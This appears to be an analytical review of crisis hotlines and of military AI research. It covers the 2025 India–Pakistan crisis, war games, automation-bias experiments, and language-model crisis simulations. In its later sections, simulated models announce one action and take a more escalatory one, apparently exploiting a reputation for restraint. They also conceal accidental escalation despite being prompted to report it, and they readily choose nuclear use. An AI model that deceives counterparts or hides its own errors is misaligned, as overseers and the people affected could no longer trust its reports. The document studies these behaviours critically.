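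Burns and Naryshkin used the channel again after the Wagner mercenary group marched towards Moscow in June 2023. According to American press reports, Burns told Naryshkin that the United States had nothing to do with the mutiny. Naryshkin confirmed the call but said they had mostly discussed Ukraine.

### India and Pakistan in May 2025

India and Pakistan have had a hotline between their directors general of military operations since 1971. In March 2022 India accidentally fired a cruise missile into Pakistan. It killed nobody, but India did not publicly admit the mistake for two days, and Pakistan complained that India had not told it immediately. India, like China, therefore left a hotline unused when using it might have been embarrassing.

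The 2025 crisis was far more dangerous. On 22 April gunmen killed 26 people near Pahalgam, in Indian-controlled Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement. On 7 May India struck what it called militant camps in Pakistan and Pakistani-controlled Kashmir. India says it told Pakistan soon afterwards that it had not aimed at the Pakistani military. The message did little to limit the fighting, which began with a large air battle and grew over the next three days to include drones, missiles and artillery.

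Early on 10 May India hit several Pakistani air bases, including Nur Khan, which is close to the headquarters of the organisation that manages Pakistan's nuclear weapons. Rana Sanaullah, an adviser to Pakistan's prime minister, later said in a television interview that the military had only 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether a missile approaching the base carried a nuclear warhead. Sanaullah is a politician and had reasons to make India look reckless, but the problem he described is real, because nobody can deliver an explanation over a hotline in 45 seconds.

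Pakistan's military operations chief then tried to call his Indian counterpart. According to India's foreign ministry, he could not get through on the hotline at first because of a technical fault, so Pakistan's embassy in Delhi passed on the request at 12:37. The two generals spoke at 15:35 and agreed to stop all firing from 17:00. Each side accused the other of violations that night, and a second call on 12 May kept the ceasefire in place.

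The generals could agree quickly because their governments had already decided to stop, though the two countries disagree about why. Donald Trump said that the United States had brokered the ceasefire, and Pakistan thanked him. India insisted that the two militaries had settled it between themselves. American officials had been calling both governments. Either way, the two sides still had to talk directly to set a time for the ceasefire, and arranging that conversation took three hours even though both wanted it.

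Forged media spread widely during the fighting. One altered video showed Pakistan's military spokesman admitting the loss of two fighter jets. Hundreds of thousands of people saw it on the social network X, and several Indian news outlets reported it as genuine. There is no public evidence that it misled either government. A system that estimates an adversary's position from news and social media would be easier to mislead, because it would find the same false statement in several apparently separate outlets.

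In October 2025 an Indian general, Rajiv Kumar Sahni, said that the army had used AI tools during the operation to analyse intelligence on Pakistani forces. This is better evidence of military AI in the conflict than Kimball's brief remark about India's attack, though it is an officer's description of his own side's success. It does not suggest that software judged whether Pakistan would escalate, or that anyone used it to decide when to call.

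### The promises of 2026

According to officials, relations between the American and Chinese militaries improved in 2025 and 2026. Robson (2026) quotes a Pentagon official, Alvaro Smith, who said at the Chinese embassy in July that communication was "stronger than it has been in years". At the same event, China's ambassador listed four subjects on which Washington should not challenge Beijing, beginning with Taiwan. China has usually cut off contact over disputes like these, so the improvement may not survive the next one. The Watch cites a Politico report that talks up to the spring of 2025 had not produced a reliable crisis link at any level.

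Xi visited Washington in September 2026. Xinhua's *Chinese, U.S. militaries agree to strengthen crisis communication, prevention* (2026) reports that the two militaries agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". Their working group on the subject met in Washington on 2 and 3 November. According to the Pentagon's account, relayed in Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026), officials discussed additional channels and faster ways to communicate. China's defence ministry spoke of avoiding miscalculation, according to Global Times' *Chinese and US defense establishments maintain coordination on dialogues at different levels* (2026). Neither account mentions a signing. The meeting was only the fourth since the two sides set up the group in 2020, although the Pentagon calls it annual.

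In mid-November the Russian magazine Profil, citing the South China Morning Post, reported that the two sides were still negotiating the memorandum and hoped to finish before a summit in Shenzhen. It blamed the slow progress on disagreements within the American administration, so this time Beijing apparently did not cause the delay. The summit has since taken place, and neither government appears to have announced a signing by early December 2026.

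The older maritime talks did go ahead. Xinhua's *China, U.S. hold military maritime consultative agreement working group meeting* (2026) describes meetings in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November, at which officers reviewed how well both sides had followed the rules for encounters between their ships and aircraft. China cancelled these talks in 2022, so their return is a modest gain. If they continue through the next dispute over Taiwan, that will be better evidence of China's intentions than a signed agreement would be.

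On 19 November Xi, Putin and Trump met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The Arms Control Association notes that their joint statement set out no steps for managing those risks. The leaders also repeated that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". Their countries had endorsed the same sentence in January 2022, together with Britain and France. The following month Russia invaded Ukraine and began making nuclear threats.

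China may have become slightly more open to nuclear arms control talks. Xi's published remarks did not repeat China's usual position that the United States and Russia must make deep cuts before it will negotiate. This is weak evidence, because the omission doesn't commit China to negotiating. China and the United States last held formal talks on the subject in November 2023, and China declined to continue them because of American arms transfers to Taiwan.

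The day before the summit, the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Trump, Xi, and Putin's nuclear moment* (2026) suggested several practical results, including better crisis channels between Washington and Beijing and talks on notifying each other of missile tests. The joint statement included neither. Lawder and Chiacu (2026) report in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* that, according to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, the two leaders agreed that humans should take part in military decisions involving AI. Russia already has launch notice agreements with both countries, but an American radar crew that detects a Chinese missile test still has no agreed notice to check it against.

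## War games and experiments with people

Even if governments keep people in military decisions that involve AI, as Trump and Xi reportedly agreed to do, those people may misuse a machine's advice or misread an adversary's machines. No real nuclear crisis has left a good enough public record to show how often this happens, so researchers put people into invented crises. In a war game, players take roles in a scenario, make decisions and learn from the organisers what happened next. In a survey experiment, many people separately read the same case, except for one detail that the researchers vary at random. A difference in the answers between versions must then come from that detail or from chance.

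### What a war game can show

Suppose twelve teams of officers play Blue on the night of the explosion, and nine of them bomb Red's missile batteries. The organisers can learn how each team reached its decision by listening to its discussions. Perhaps four teams thought the software's figure of 70 percent meant three separate sensors agreed, and nobody suggested telephoning Red because the list of options didn't mention it. If even one team makes a mistake, a government knows its own officers could make it too, and can change their training or the software.

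The nine bombings do not show that a real Blue would attack three times out of four. With only twelve teams, the result is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 43 to 95 percent. The players also know that nobody will die. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, add that games give players an unrealistic bias towards action, and that players' backgrounds and moods are hard to control for. They complain that most of the supposedly analytic games they have reviewed have too few control games for comparison.

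The rules can also suppress useful doubts. The Hoover Institution (2023), a research centre at Stanford University, asked players in its US-China game to respect the game's structure even where it seemed unrealistic. A game can't go on if the players dispute the scenario, but a real official who thinks a report looks wrong ought to dispute it. Games like this are therefore better at showing what people do with an assessment than whether they would have believed it.

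Human players are still worth including in war games. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) recounts that when the American military tried replacing them with computer models in early war games, play became more "rational" but nuclear use increased. Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie argue in *War on the Rocks* that a war game is a method for studying how people think, so a game that only machines play reveals little about a conflict that people control.

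### Signalling with autonomous forces

RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020) draws on a war game about a conventional conflict in which the players commanded AI and autonomous forces. Players could choose how much their machines did without human approval, and they used these settings to show resolve. This resembles the signalling tactic of tying one's hands, because a player who gave a machine more freedom also gave up some control over what happened next. At sea, Red could not see Blue's setting and would have to rely on what Blue said it was.

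RAND also concluded that crewed forces may deter better than uncrewed ones. A likely reason is that an attacker is more likely to expect retaliation for killing sailors than for sinking a drone. But RAND found that replacing crewed forces with uncrewed ones may not look like a weaker security commitment. Both findings can be true if allies and attackers care about different things, but one exploratory game can't establish that.

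The speed of the autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation in the game. This shows that such escalation can happen, but not how often it would. RAND also warned that machines will probably be worse than people at understanding signals, especially those of de-escalation. That was six years ago, and current language models may understand a diplomatic message much better than the systems RAND had in mind.

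In NSI's more recent game, *Playing the Adversary* (2026), fifteen NATO defence attachés and senior military representatives faced a Russia played by ChatGPT. In the five-turn game, a Russian drilling platform with a naval escort had anchored in Norway's exclusive economic zone near Svalbard, and NATO had to decide whether this was a commercial venture or a military encroachment. The game was a good way to study how allies argue about an ambiguous act, but it did not test how people use AI advice, because the model was their opponent. NSI instructed the model to consider the risk of escalation every turn, which may have made it more careful than Moscow would be.

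### The Hoover games on Taiwan

Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs war-gaming at the Hoover Institution, has run games about AI and crisis escalation for several years. Keating (2026), a journalist, played one in autumn 2025 and describes it in detail in *How AI could make wars go nuclear*. The scenario is set in May 2026, after the United States has announced a sale of missiles that would help Taiwan resist a Chinese invasion. China holds huge exercises as a show of force, and the United States sends an aircraft carrier to exercise with Australian and Japanese forces. Chinese militia have already fired on an American helicopter without hurting anyone.

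Keating's team of political staffers and China specialists played the vice-chairs of China's Central Military Commission. They had to advise Xi on whether to switch on an AI system that would coordinate the fleet's defences and could fire on its own. The system had reached 95 percent accuracy in tests. At that rate, it would misclassify about ten of 200 ships and aircraft in a crowded strait.

The team recommended switching the system on but requiring a person to give the final order to fire. A few days later the system malfunctioned anyway, fired on an American ship and killed several people. American ships began to patrol with Taiwan's navy, and Chinese intelligence reported that Trump was close to declaring an alliance with Taiwan. Every group in the session required human approval to fire and kept that requirement as the crisis got worse.

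The organisers wrote the exercises and the malfunction into the script, so the game is not evidence that such events are likely or that human approval would fail to prevent them. The players' insistence on human approval is better evidence, because they chose it themselves. But they were people from Washington playing Chinese leaders, and real Chinese officers might trust the system more or less than they did.

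Lamparth and colleagues used a similar game, also set in 2026, to compare people with language models. They recruited 214 people with military, government, intelligence or academic backgrounds and grouped them into 48 teams. Each team advised the American president while small Chinese militia boats crowded a carrier group near the Taiwan Strait. The president's priorities, in order, were to protect American lives, limit damage to the carrier group and avoid escalation.

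In the first move, the teams recommended rules for using a new AI weapon. The researchers randomly varied how accurate the weapon was and how well its crew was trained. In the second move, the teams learned that the president had used the weapon, regardless of their advice, and that a misfire had caused Chinese casualties. The researchers then varied whether China wanted to escalate or to keep the status quo.

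Only China's attitude made a measurable difference to the human teams' choices. The study was too small to show that experts ignore how reliable an AI weapon is, because the researchers could easily have missed a moderate effect. Each comparison was between two groups of about 24 teams. For an action that about half the teams chose, the groups would have to differ by roughly 28 percentage points for the difference to be statistically significant.

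The result about China matters more for crisis communication, because it suggests that people respond to an adversary's intentions even after a deadly accident. But the players learned those intentions from the organisers and had no reason to doubt them. A real president would have to infer intentions from a hotline message, a fleet's movements or a software estimate, any of which could mislead.

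The researchers then had three OpenAI models simulate the same teams, including their discussions. All three models are now badly out of date.

| Players | Chance of aggression in move two after an aggressive first move | Chance of aggression in move two after a restrained first move | Actions chosen about as often as by the human teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 94% | 65% | |
| GPT-3.5 | 98% | 85% | 16 of 21 |
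| GPT-4 | 99% | 73% | 10 of 21 |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 86% | 9 of 21 |

Human teams that began with restraint still became aggressive about two-thirds of the time after the accident. The models did so more often, although the gap between people and GPT-4 could be due to chance. The newer models were no better at imitating people overall. GPT-3.5 matched the humans on the most actions, but it was also the most likely to fire on Chinese vessels, and became more likely to do so when the researchers added the president's priorities to its instructions.

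The simulated experts hardly ever disagreed, which the researchers called "farcical harmony". Describing every player in the instructions as a strict pacifist or an aggressive sociopath made no significant difference. The lack of disagreement is a serious flaw in a substitute for human advisers, because an adviser who disagrees may be the one who notices a mistake.

Results from newer runs are mixed. Keating reports that popular chatbots readily turned to nuclear threats and weapons when they played Schneider's games. League and Dawson's models avoided war in two versions of a border crisis between nuclear-armed states, but used nuclear weapons when one side had the explicit goal of settling the dispute on its own terms. League and Dawson suspect that the goal causes the escalation, though they ran each version only a few times. The same could be true of people, but Lamparth and colleagues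 gave all their human teams the same three priorities, so their study can't show how the teams would have acted with different priorities.

### How people treat a machine's advice

In a war game, it can be hard to tell whether players believed a machine or just went along with it. Survey experiments can test this more directly by asking participants for a judgement before and after the advice. Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg (2022) noted in *Algorithms and Influence Artificial Intelligence and Crisis Decision-Making* that countries were investing more and more in military AI, but few researchers had studied how it affects military decisions. Later experiments have looked for automation bias and for its opposite, algorithm aversion, in which people reject a machine's advice despite evidence that they should rely on it.

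The largest experiment, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), tested 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants had seven or ten seconds to judge from the wings and tail whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then got advice, which was right or wrong at random, and could change their answer. Some read that the advice came from an AI algorithm, and others that it came from a human analyst. The researchers also varied whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still being tested.

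People with the least background in AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little more relied on it too much, and this levelled off among people with the most background. If the pattern holds for governments, the officials most likely to rely on AI too much may be those who have used a chatbot a few times and think they understand it. The study is less informative about experts, since only 25 of the 9,000 participants answered both of its quiz questions about AI correctly.

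Soldiers may do better than the general public. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US military academy, and compared them with 702 young, university-educated people from the earlier sample. When the AI was wrong on the easier pictures, members of the public switched to its answer about 18 percent of the time and cadets about 8 percent, after adjustment for differences between the groups. The cadets also paid more attention to how well tested the adviser was. They changed 8.5 percent of their answers for a well-tested adviser and 4.6 percent for one still being tested, while the public changed 11.7 and 11.4 percent.

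The cadets' training may be one reason for the difference in automation bias, but they also took the test three years after the earlier participants, when AI and its mistakes were more familiar. The cadets were also better at recognising aircraft, scoring 77 percent in practice against the earlier participants' 52 percent, but the difference in automation bias remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores. Horowitz told Defense One (2026) that the cadets' training is probably not representative of the average military. Cadets in their early twenties are also not much like the generals who would advise a president.

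Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 percent of trials, which would make algorithm aversion much more common than automation bias. This figure looks doubtful. The researchers say they counted only trials in which the AI contradicted the person's first answer. But they counted 1,592 trials for the public, and the design should have produced about 1,560 easier trials with AI advice in total, including those in which the AI agreed. Many of the "rejections" therefore probably came from people who had already answered correctly and had no reason to change their answer.

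Algorithm aversion can still be deadly. In 1988 the crew of the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people aboard. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew rejected that identification. The experiment also couldn't measure errors of omission, in which people fail to act because a machine gives no warning.

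As with the two warning tools, a second check adds little if the second officer sees only the first officer's report. *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War — and No One Seems to Care* (Biddle, 2026) relays a CNN investigation of an incident in spring 2026. According to CNN, an analyst at US Special Operations Command used a language model to produce an intelligence report that wrongly linked a Chinese ship in the Middle East to a nuclear weapons programme, and American forces quickly prepared to intercept the ship. The title overstates the evidence, because preparing to stop a ship is still some way from war. But the incident is close to what Shanahan feared, that a general-purpose model's output would spread from an ordinary task into a much larger decision.

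### How leaders read threats

People also differ in how they read the adversary. In the experiment by Yarhi-Milo and colleagues, Israeli legislators took costly signals seriously but varied considerably in how credible they found the same signal. The differences depended on their general outlook on foreign policy rather than on their military or political experience. A deployment may therefore convince one member of Red's leadership but not another, even if both have served in the navy.

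*Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) comes closest to studying a show of resolve that involves AI. In its scenario, Russia invades Estonia in 2030 and warns NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against its forces. Participants first read a vague warning, then an explicit threat to launch at least one nuclear weapon at Britain or other European countries. In some versions, an AI system would launch it automatically. The participants were two samples of the British public, of 800 and about 1,060 people, and 117 members of the British parliament (MPs).

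In the first public sample, automation raised the estimated chance of a nuclear attack by about 12 percentage points compared with an explicit threat without automation. The share who strongly opposed defying the threat rose from 10.9 to 20 percent. The second sample read a milder description, which omitted that a computer would make the final decision. Automation still made the threat more credible, but its effect on people's willingness to defy the threat was no longer statistically significant.

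| MPs' average answer | Vague threat | Explicit threat without automation | Explicit automated threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO defied the threat | 34.3% | 38.5% | 39.1% |
| Effectiveness of the threat on a seven-point scale (higher means less willing to defy it) | 2.5 | 2.8 | 3.0 |

MPs thought a nuclear attack about equally likely whether or not Russia automated the launch, but they were about 9 percentage points less likely to support defying the automated threat. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have been less sure of their estimates when a computer was in charge, or may have expected voters to forgive them more easily for backing down. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) later summarised the results more simply, saying that automation made the threats more credible and people more willing to back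 down. For MPs, only the second claim holds when automated threats are compared with equally explicit threats from a human leader.

The scenario also removed the main practical difficulty with automated threats, which is that a real government might suspect a bluff. Participants read that British and American intelligence agencies had confirmed that the system was switched on. In the public samples, explicit threats also made Russia seem more dangerous than a vague threat did and increased support for military spending, so Russia might win the dispute over Estonia but then face a better-armed Britain.

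### The experiment nobody has run

None of these studies isolates how private contact, a show of force or shared information affects people who are also getting advice from AI, and no other study published in 2025 or 2026 appears to do so. Lamparth and colleagues told players what China wanted without making them judge its messages. Schwartz and Horowitz varied an adversary's threat, but gave the people who received it no AI adviser. In an earlier war game that Schwartz and Horowitz describe, Schneider and two colleagues let some teams exploit a weakness in the enemy's nuclear command networks. Between 11 and 21 percent of the groups with this advantage launched a nuclear attack in one scenario. This is useful evidence about secret capabilities, but it doesn't show whether talking would have helped. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* suggests that AI could change how states perceive the balance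 of power and so cause inadvertent escalation. That is a reason to test what happens when rivals know more about each other's systems.

The missing experiment could use the frigate case. Every team would play Blue and receive the same 70 percent estimate that Red had attacked, but half the teams would get it from software and half from human analysts. Random assignment would determine which teams also get a private denial from Red, which see Red keep its bombers on the ground, and which receive Red's seabed recordings. Each team would estimate the chance of a deliberate attack before and after this new information, then decide whether to strike. The earlier calculations imply that a denial Red would send whether or not it had attacked should leave the estimate unchanged, while recordings that are hard to fake should lower it a lot. If the recordings persuaded teams with human analysts but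 not teams with software, AI would be making shared information less effective.

The main obstacle is the number of players needed. Suppose the recordings cut the share of teams that strike from 50 to 35 percent. Researchers would need about 340 teams for an 80 percent chance of detecting this, or roughly 1,500 experts at Lamparth and colleagues' average team size. They could test all three tools on the same teams by giving each team a random combination, but would need many more teams to find out whether AI advice weakens any of the tools. Language models are appealing as substitute players largely because they can play thousands of such games.

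## Simulated crises played by language models

In such a game, a program sends each model a text that gives it a role, a scenario and a list of permitted actions, and the model replies with its choice. In the frigate case, one model would play Blue's president and another Red's leader. Each might first write reasoning hidden from the other, then a message to the other side, then an action from the list, such as recalling the submarines or bombing the coastal batteries. The program applies the rules, calculates each side's gains and losses, adds them to the record and starts the next turn. The models have access to earlier turns only through what the program includes in the text it sends them.

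The list of actions is usually an escalation ladder, an idea the American strategist Herman Kahn set out in 1965. It treats a conflict as a series of steps from diplomatic protest to nuclear war. Researchers can number the steps and compare how far each model escalates. They can also read the model's private reasoning, but the model writes it because the prompt asks for it, and it may not show what caused the choice.

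*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), by Rivera and colleagues, set the pattern for these simulations. Five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, made decisions for invented nations while a "world model" described the consequences. The five models could negotiate trade agreements, send messages, launch cyberattacks or use nuclear weapons. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), peaceful actions were more common than violent ones, but all five models escalated early on, sometimes suddenly, and most of them occasionally took extremely violent or nuclear action. A 2025 study of 12 later models found much the same. Messages were only one of many possible actions in these games, so the results provide little evidence about whether a model's actions match the commitments in its messages.

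### Payne's tournament

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), the strategy scholar Kenneth Payne had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear powers. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. Developers have since replaced all three models with stronger ones.

The two invented states resemble the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Alpha has 1,944 nuclear warheads to Beta's 347, but Beta has the larger army. On each turn, a model assesses the situation and its opponent, forecasts the opponent's next move, announces what it intends to do, and then chooses an action, which can differ from what it announced. Both sides move at the same time.

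The ladder has 30 rungs, with values from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for an all-out nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. The models see only the rungs' descriptions, not their values. Each nuclear-level action, including alerts and threats, has a 5 to 15 percent chance of an accident that moves it up by one to three rungs. Only the side that had the accident knows the escalation was accidental.

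The side that goes higher on the ladder gains territory, and a lead of five points wins the game. Nine games had no deadline in the scenario and could run for up to 40 turns. The other twelve had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, after which the side with more territory won.

### One game, turn by turn

GPT-5.2 played Alpha against Gemini's Beta in a scenario called Regime Survival. The prompt told each side that the other was trying to overthrow its government and set a deadline of 20 turns.

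By turn 8 the war had gone nuclear. Gemini wrote in its private reasoning that this "changes the strategic calculus but does not end it". On turn 13, GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that time pressure and the threat to its survival might bias its assessment towards the worst case.

On turn 17, GPT-5.2 announced that it would move tactical nuclear weapons forward, and did so. On turn 18, it announced a nuclear threat but carried out only a conventional assault. It was losing territory, and turn 20 was close. On turn 19, it announced several tactical nuclear strikes and chose to carry them out. In its reasoning, it described this as a "controlled but decisive matching move" and ruled out attacks on population centres.

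Gemini had identified that GPT-5.2 often did less than it announced, and forecast that GPT-5.2 would make an all-out conventional effort. An accident then moved GPT-5.2's action three rungs up the escalation ladder to strategic nuclear war, which ended the game.

Payne describes GPT-5.2 as having built a reputation for restraint and then exploited it, but leaves open whether it did so intentionally. The reasoning quoted from turn 19 gives little support for planned deception. In it, GPT-5.2 discusses the lost territory, the coming deadline and the nuclear strikes it expected from Gemini.

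GPT-5.2's last announcement was also true, but Gemini could not have used it, because the program showed each side's announcement only on the following turn. The paper elsewhere describes announcements as communication within a turn, but under its detailed rules neither side could read the other's announcement for that turn before acting. The tournament therefore tests how a reputation forms over many turns, not whether a private message before an attack would have changed either side's decision, which is what Blue and Red need to know.

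### Words and deeds

Payne counted a deed as matching an announcement if the two were within 50 points on the hidden scale.

| Model | Deed matched words | Deed went further | Deed fell short | Games in which it reached nuclear use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 71.7% | 17.8% | 10.5% | 86% |
| GPT-5.2 | 75.3% | 9.9% | 14.8% | 64% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50.0% | 24.2% | 25.8% | 79% |

At low levels of escalation, Claude did what it had announced 84 percent of the time. It went further than announced in 70 percent of cases at middle levels and in 60 percent near the top. Payne reads this as a strategy of earning trust when little was at stake and exploiting it later.

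The way honesty was measured may explain some of the pattern. The lower rungs are mostly ten points apart, so a model that announced a formal protest and then sent troops across the border would still count as honest. The upper rungs are at least 75 points apart, with one exception near the top, so going a single step beyond the announcement usually counts as dishonest. If Payne sorted the turns by the action taken, overshooting would also have put a turn in a higher group by definition. Claude may have been as unreliable at the top of the ladder as Payne says, but its honesty at the bottom is less certain.

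A reputation for truthfulness didn't always help. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 mostly announced restraint and practised it. Its opponents learned that they could safely escalate, and it lost every such game against another model. Claude playing against itself had the highest mutual credibility in the tournament, but that game went nuclear on turn 4 and ended on turn 7. GPT-5.2 against itself lasted all 40 turns and never went beyond announcing that nuclear weapons were under consideration. In both games the players believed each other, but they expected different actions from their opponents. Each of these two results comes from a single game, so they illustrate the point but don't establish it.

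### Threats and nuclear use

The models made 285 explicit threats of the form "if you do this, we will do that". In 77 cases (27 percent), the opponent de-escalated on the next turn. Payne concludes that threats failed more often than they succeeded.

Payne's count probably understates how well the threats worked. Many threats are meant to stop an opponent from going further, and they succeed if it stays where it is, but the count groups that outcome with escalation. It also lacks a comparison with turns on which nobody made a threat. Threats would look fairly useful if opponents de-escalated after only 15 percent of those turns, and harmful if they did so after 40 percent. GPT-5.2 made 241 of the 285 threats, so the total mainly reflects one model that often failed to carry them out.

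Shows of force worked no better. Opponents de-escalated 25 percent of the time after nuclear-level actions (alerts and above). They did so less often after nuclear strikes, although the paper reports the rate as 18 percent in one place and 14 percent (4 of 28 cases) in another.

At least one side reached tactical nuclear use in 95 percent of the games, and 76 percent reached threats of strategic nuclear attack. Strategic nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and accidents caused the other two after GPT-5.2 had chosen a lower level of escalation. The paper's table still attributes those two to GPT-5.2, so the table's figures for tactical use may also include accidents.

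No model chose any of the eight rungs that involved a concession. Payne finds this alarming, but the game's rules could explain it more simply. Suppose one side is fighting an all-out conventional war, which scores 100 on the game's hidden scale. Its opponent would gain no territory by matching it, gain some by using a tactical nuclear weapon (450), and lose some by making even a symbolic concession (−5). Threats against cities counted for much more once either side had used a nuclear weapon. Nuclear combat wore down both sides' forces, but the outcome counted as mutual destruction only if both chose the top rung on the same turn. The models didn't know the numbers, but they could see territory change hands, and a player trying to win had little reason to concede.

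In Payne's simulations, GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Its win rate against other models rose from zero to 75 percent. The more frightening stories in the deadline scenarios can't fully explain this change. In one, the models were told that their opponent was about to launch and that success required "decisive nuclear action". But GPT-5.2 also used nuclear weapons in a dispute over mineral deposits, when it was behind on the last turn and its reasoning included the phrase "no future turn to recover".

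The game's deadline differs from the six hours that Blue and Red have, because nobody can retaliate after the game's last turn. A real government that fires at its deadline still has to face the consequences, including possible retaliation. The result is a good reason to test any military model under time pressure, but it is weaker evidence that time pressure alone would make such a model recommend a nuclear strike.

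### Accidents that nobody admitted

Accidents happened on 46 turns, in 18 of the 21 games. The program told the affected model that its action had gone further than intended and prompted it to consider saying so, but no model ever did. Some of the private reasoning was instead about how to benefit from looking reckless.

The opponents treated accidents as deliberate, which was sometimes a serious mistake. Suppose a state deliberately goes further than it announced on 20 out of 100 nuclear-level moves, and does so by accident on another 10. An opponent who assumed that all 30 were deliberate would overestimate the state's aggression, because a third of them were accidents.

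In Payne's simulation, no agreement like the 1971 one required players to report accidents. Players also had no evidence to support an admission, so one that had acted deliberately could have made the same claim. An accident also won territory for the side that had it. The models' silence about accidents is therefore weak evidence of whether an AI adviser would recommend admitting one when a treaty required it. A government could test this cheaply by adding the treaty to the prompt, along with sensor records that the other side could check.

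### Games that add messages

Chupilkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, tested communication more directly, with a much simpler game. In each period, two agents each chose between attacking and doing nothing, and the game ended as soon as either attacked. An agent did best if it attacked while its opponent held back, second best if both held back, third best if both attacked, and worst if it held back and was attacked. Four models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each played 20 games of every version.

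| Version | Games that ended in war |
|---|---|
| Two agents, no messages, unknown length | 65% |
| Three agents | 81.3% |
| Two agents who know there are exactly ten periods | 100% |
| Two agents who can post public messages | 42.5% |

With cheap-talk messages, the war rate fell from 65 to 42.5 percent, but almost the entire fall came before any agent had read a message from the other. Agents could read each other's messages only from the second period onwards. Without messages, 51 of the 52 wars began in the first period, and with messages 33 of the 34 did. This timing makes it harder to treat the fall as evidence that crisis communication works.

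The agents must therefore have responded to knowing that they could communicate. An agent that expects to talk in the next period has a reason to keep the peace until then. After the first period, peace nearly always lasted whether or not there were messages, so the game could show little about the effect of reading them. If governments react the same way, a hotline could have some value before anyone uses it, but this experiment is very different from a real hotline.

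The messages also reduced only one kind of war. Games in which both agents attacked at once fell from 27 to 7, while games in which only one attacked rose from 25 to 27. The messages seem to have prevented attacks made out of fear, but not attacks on trusting agents by opponents that meant to attack anyway. This fits the theory that reassurance works best when both sides want peace.

*Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (Lorè, Zhu and Heydari, 2026) tested four small models in repeated two-player games. Each player sent the other one sentence to read before every move. The models switched between their two possible actions 63.8 percent of the time without messages and 18.9 percent of the time with them. Mutual cooperation was also 26 to 30 percentage points higher with messages, depending on the game.

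Without messages, two of the four models switched actions on more than 90 percent of turns, even in a game where one action was always better. The habit explains much of this result. The messages may have corrected a defect in small models more than they built trust, and larger models may not have the defect.

In both studies, the two sides sent messages as part of an abstract game, and neither side could inspect the other's forces or produce evidence. Chupilkin's channel was also public. No simulation from the past year seems to have given the two sides a private line, so the argument that secrecy makes concessions easier remains untested on models.

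### How the question changes the answer

Simulations like Payne's leave open whether a model has a stable tendency to escalate or just reacts to how researchers set up the game. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research organisation in Washington, has studied this with large sets of standard questions. Its *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (2025) covered foreign policy in general, and a newer benchmark focuses on nuclear weapons.

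*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) uses 151 scenarios and varies which real state makes the decision. Eight models answered every version five times, producing about 380,000 answers. In the 76 escalation scenarios, the models could choose no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat or nuclear use.

Each of the eight models chose nuclear use in under 2 percent of its answers but made nuclear threats in 8 to 22 percent. Five runs of the same prompt all agreed on only 43 percent of the escalation prompts. On 24 percent of them, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others, so an officer who disliked the first answer could ask again and might get a different one.

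The models' choices also depended on which state they were advising. In identical scenarios, they chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use 31 percent of the time when advising North Korea and about 10 percent when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues avoid calling this bias, because real nuclear doctrines differ. Still, if an American analyst asked a model what Pyongyang was likely to do, the answer might reflect the country's reputation more than the facts of the crisis.

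Adding sentences about a threat to the state's survival and a possible strategic nuclear strike had smaller effects. It raised the share of nuclear options by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek and by about 4 for GPT-5.2 and GLM, and made no significant difference for the other five models.

The language of the prompt can matter much more. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026), nine models advised a nuclear-armed state on the last move of a game against an opponent that had no nuclear weapons and couldn't retaliate. In a version where the state was already winning easily, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 percent of the English runs and none of the Japanese runs.

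Touchent then kept the prompt in English but told the model which language to write its analysis in. Claude launched 93 percent of the time when told to reason in English and 37 percent when told to reason in Japanese. The instruction to reason in English apparently more than doubled the launch rate, although it contained no strategic guidance. Five other models launched in most runs in every language. Neither Touchent nor Jensen and colleagues tested Chinese or Russian, so their work doesn't show whether Beijing and Washington would get different advice from the same model.

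GPT-5.2 appears in three of these studies, and its results show how much the setting matters.

| Setting | How often GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons |
|---|---|
| One multiple-choice decision for a real state (Jensen and colleagues) | Under 2% of answers |
| Long game without a deadline (Payne) | 17% of games |
| Game with a deadline (Payne) | 100% of games |
| Last move against a defenceless opponent (Touchent) | 93 to 100% of runs |

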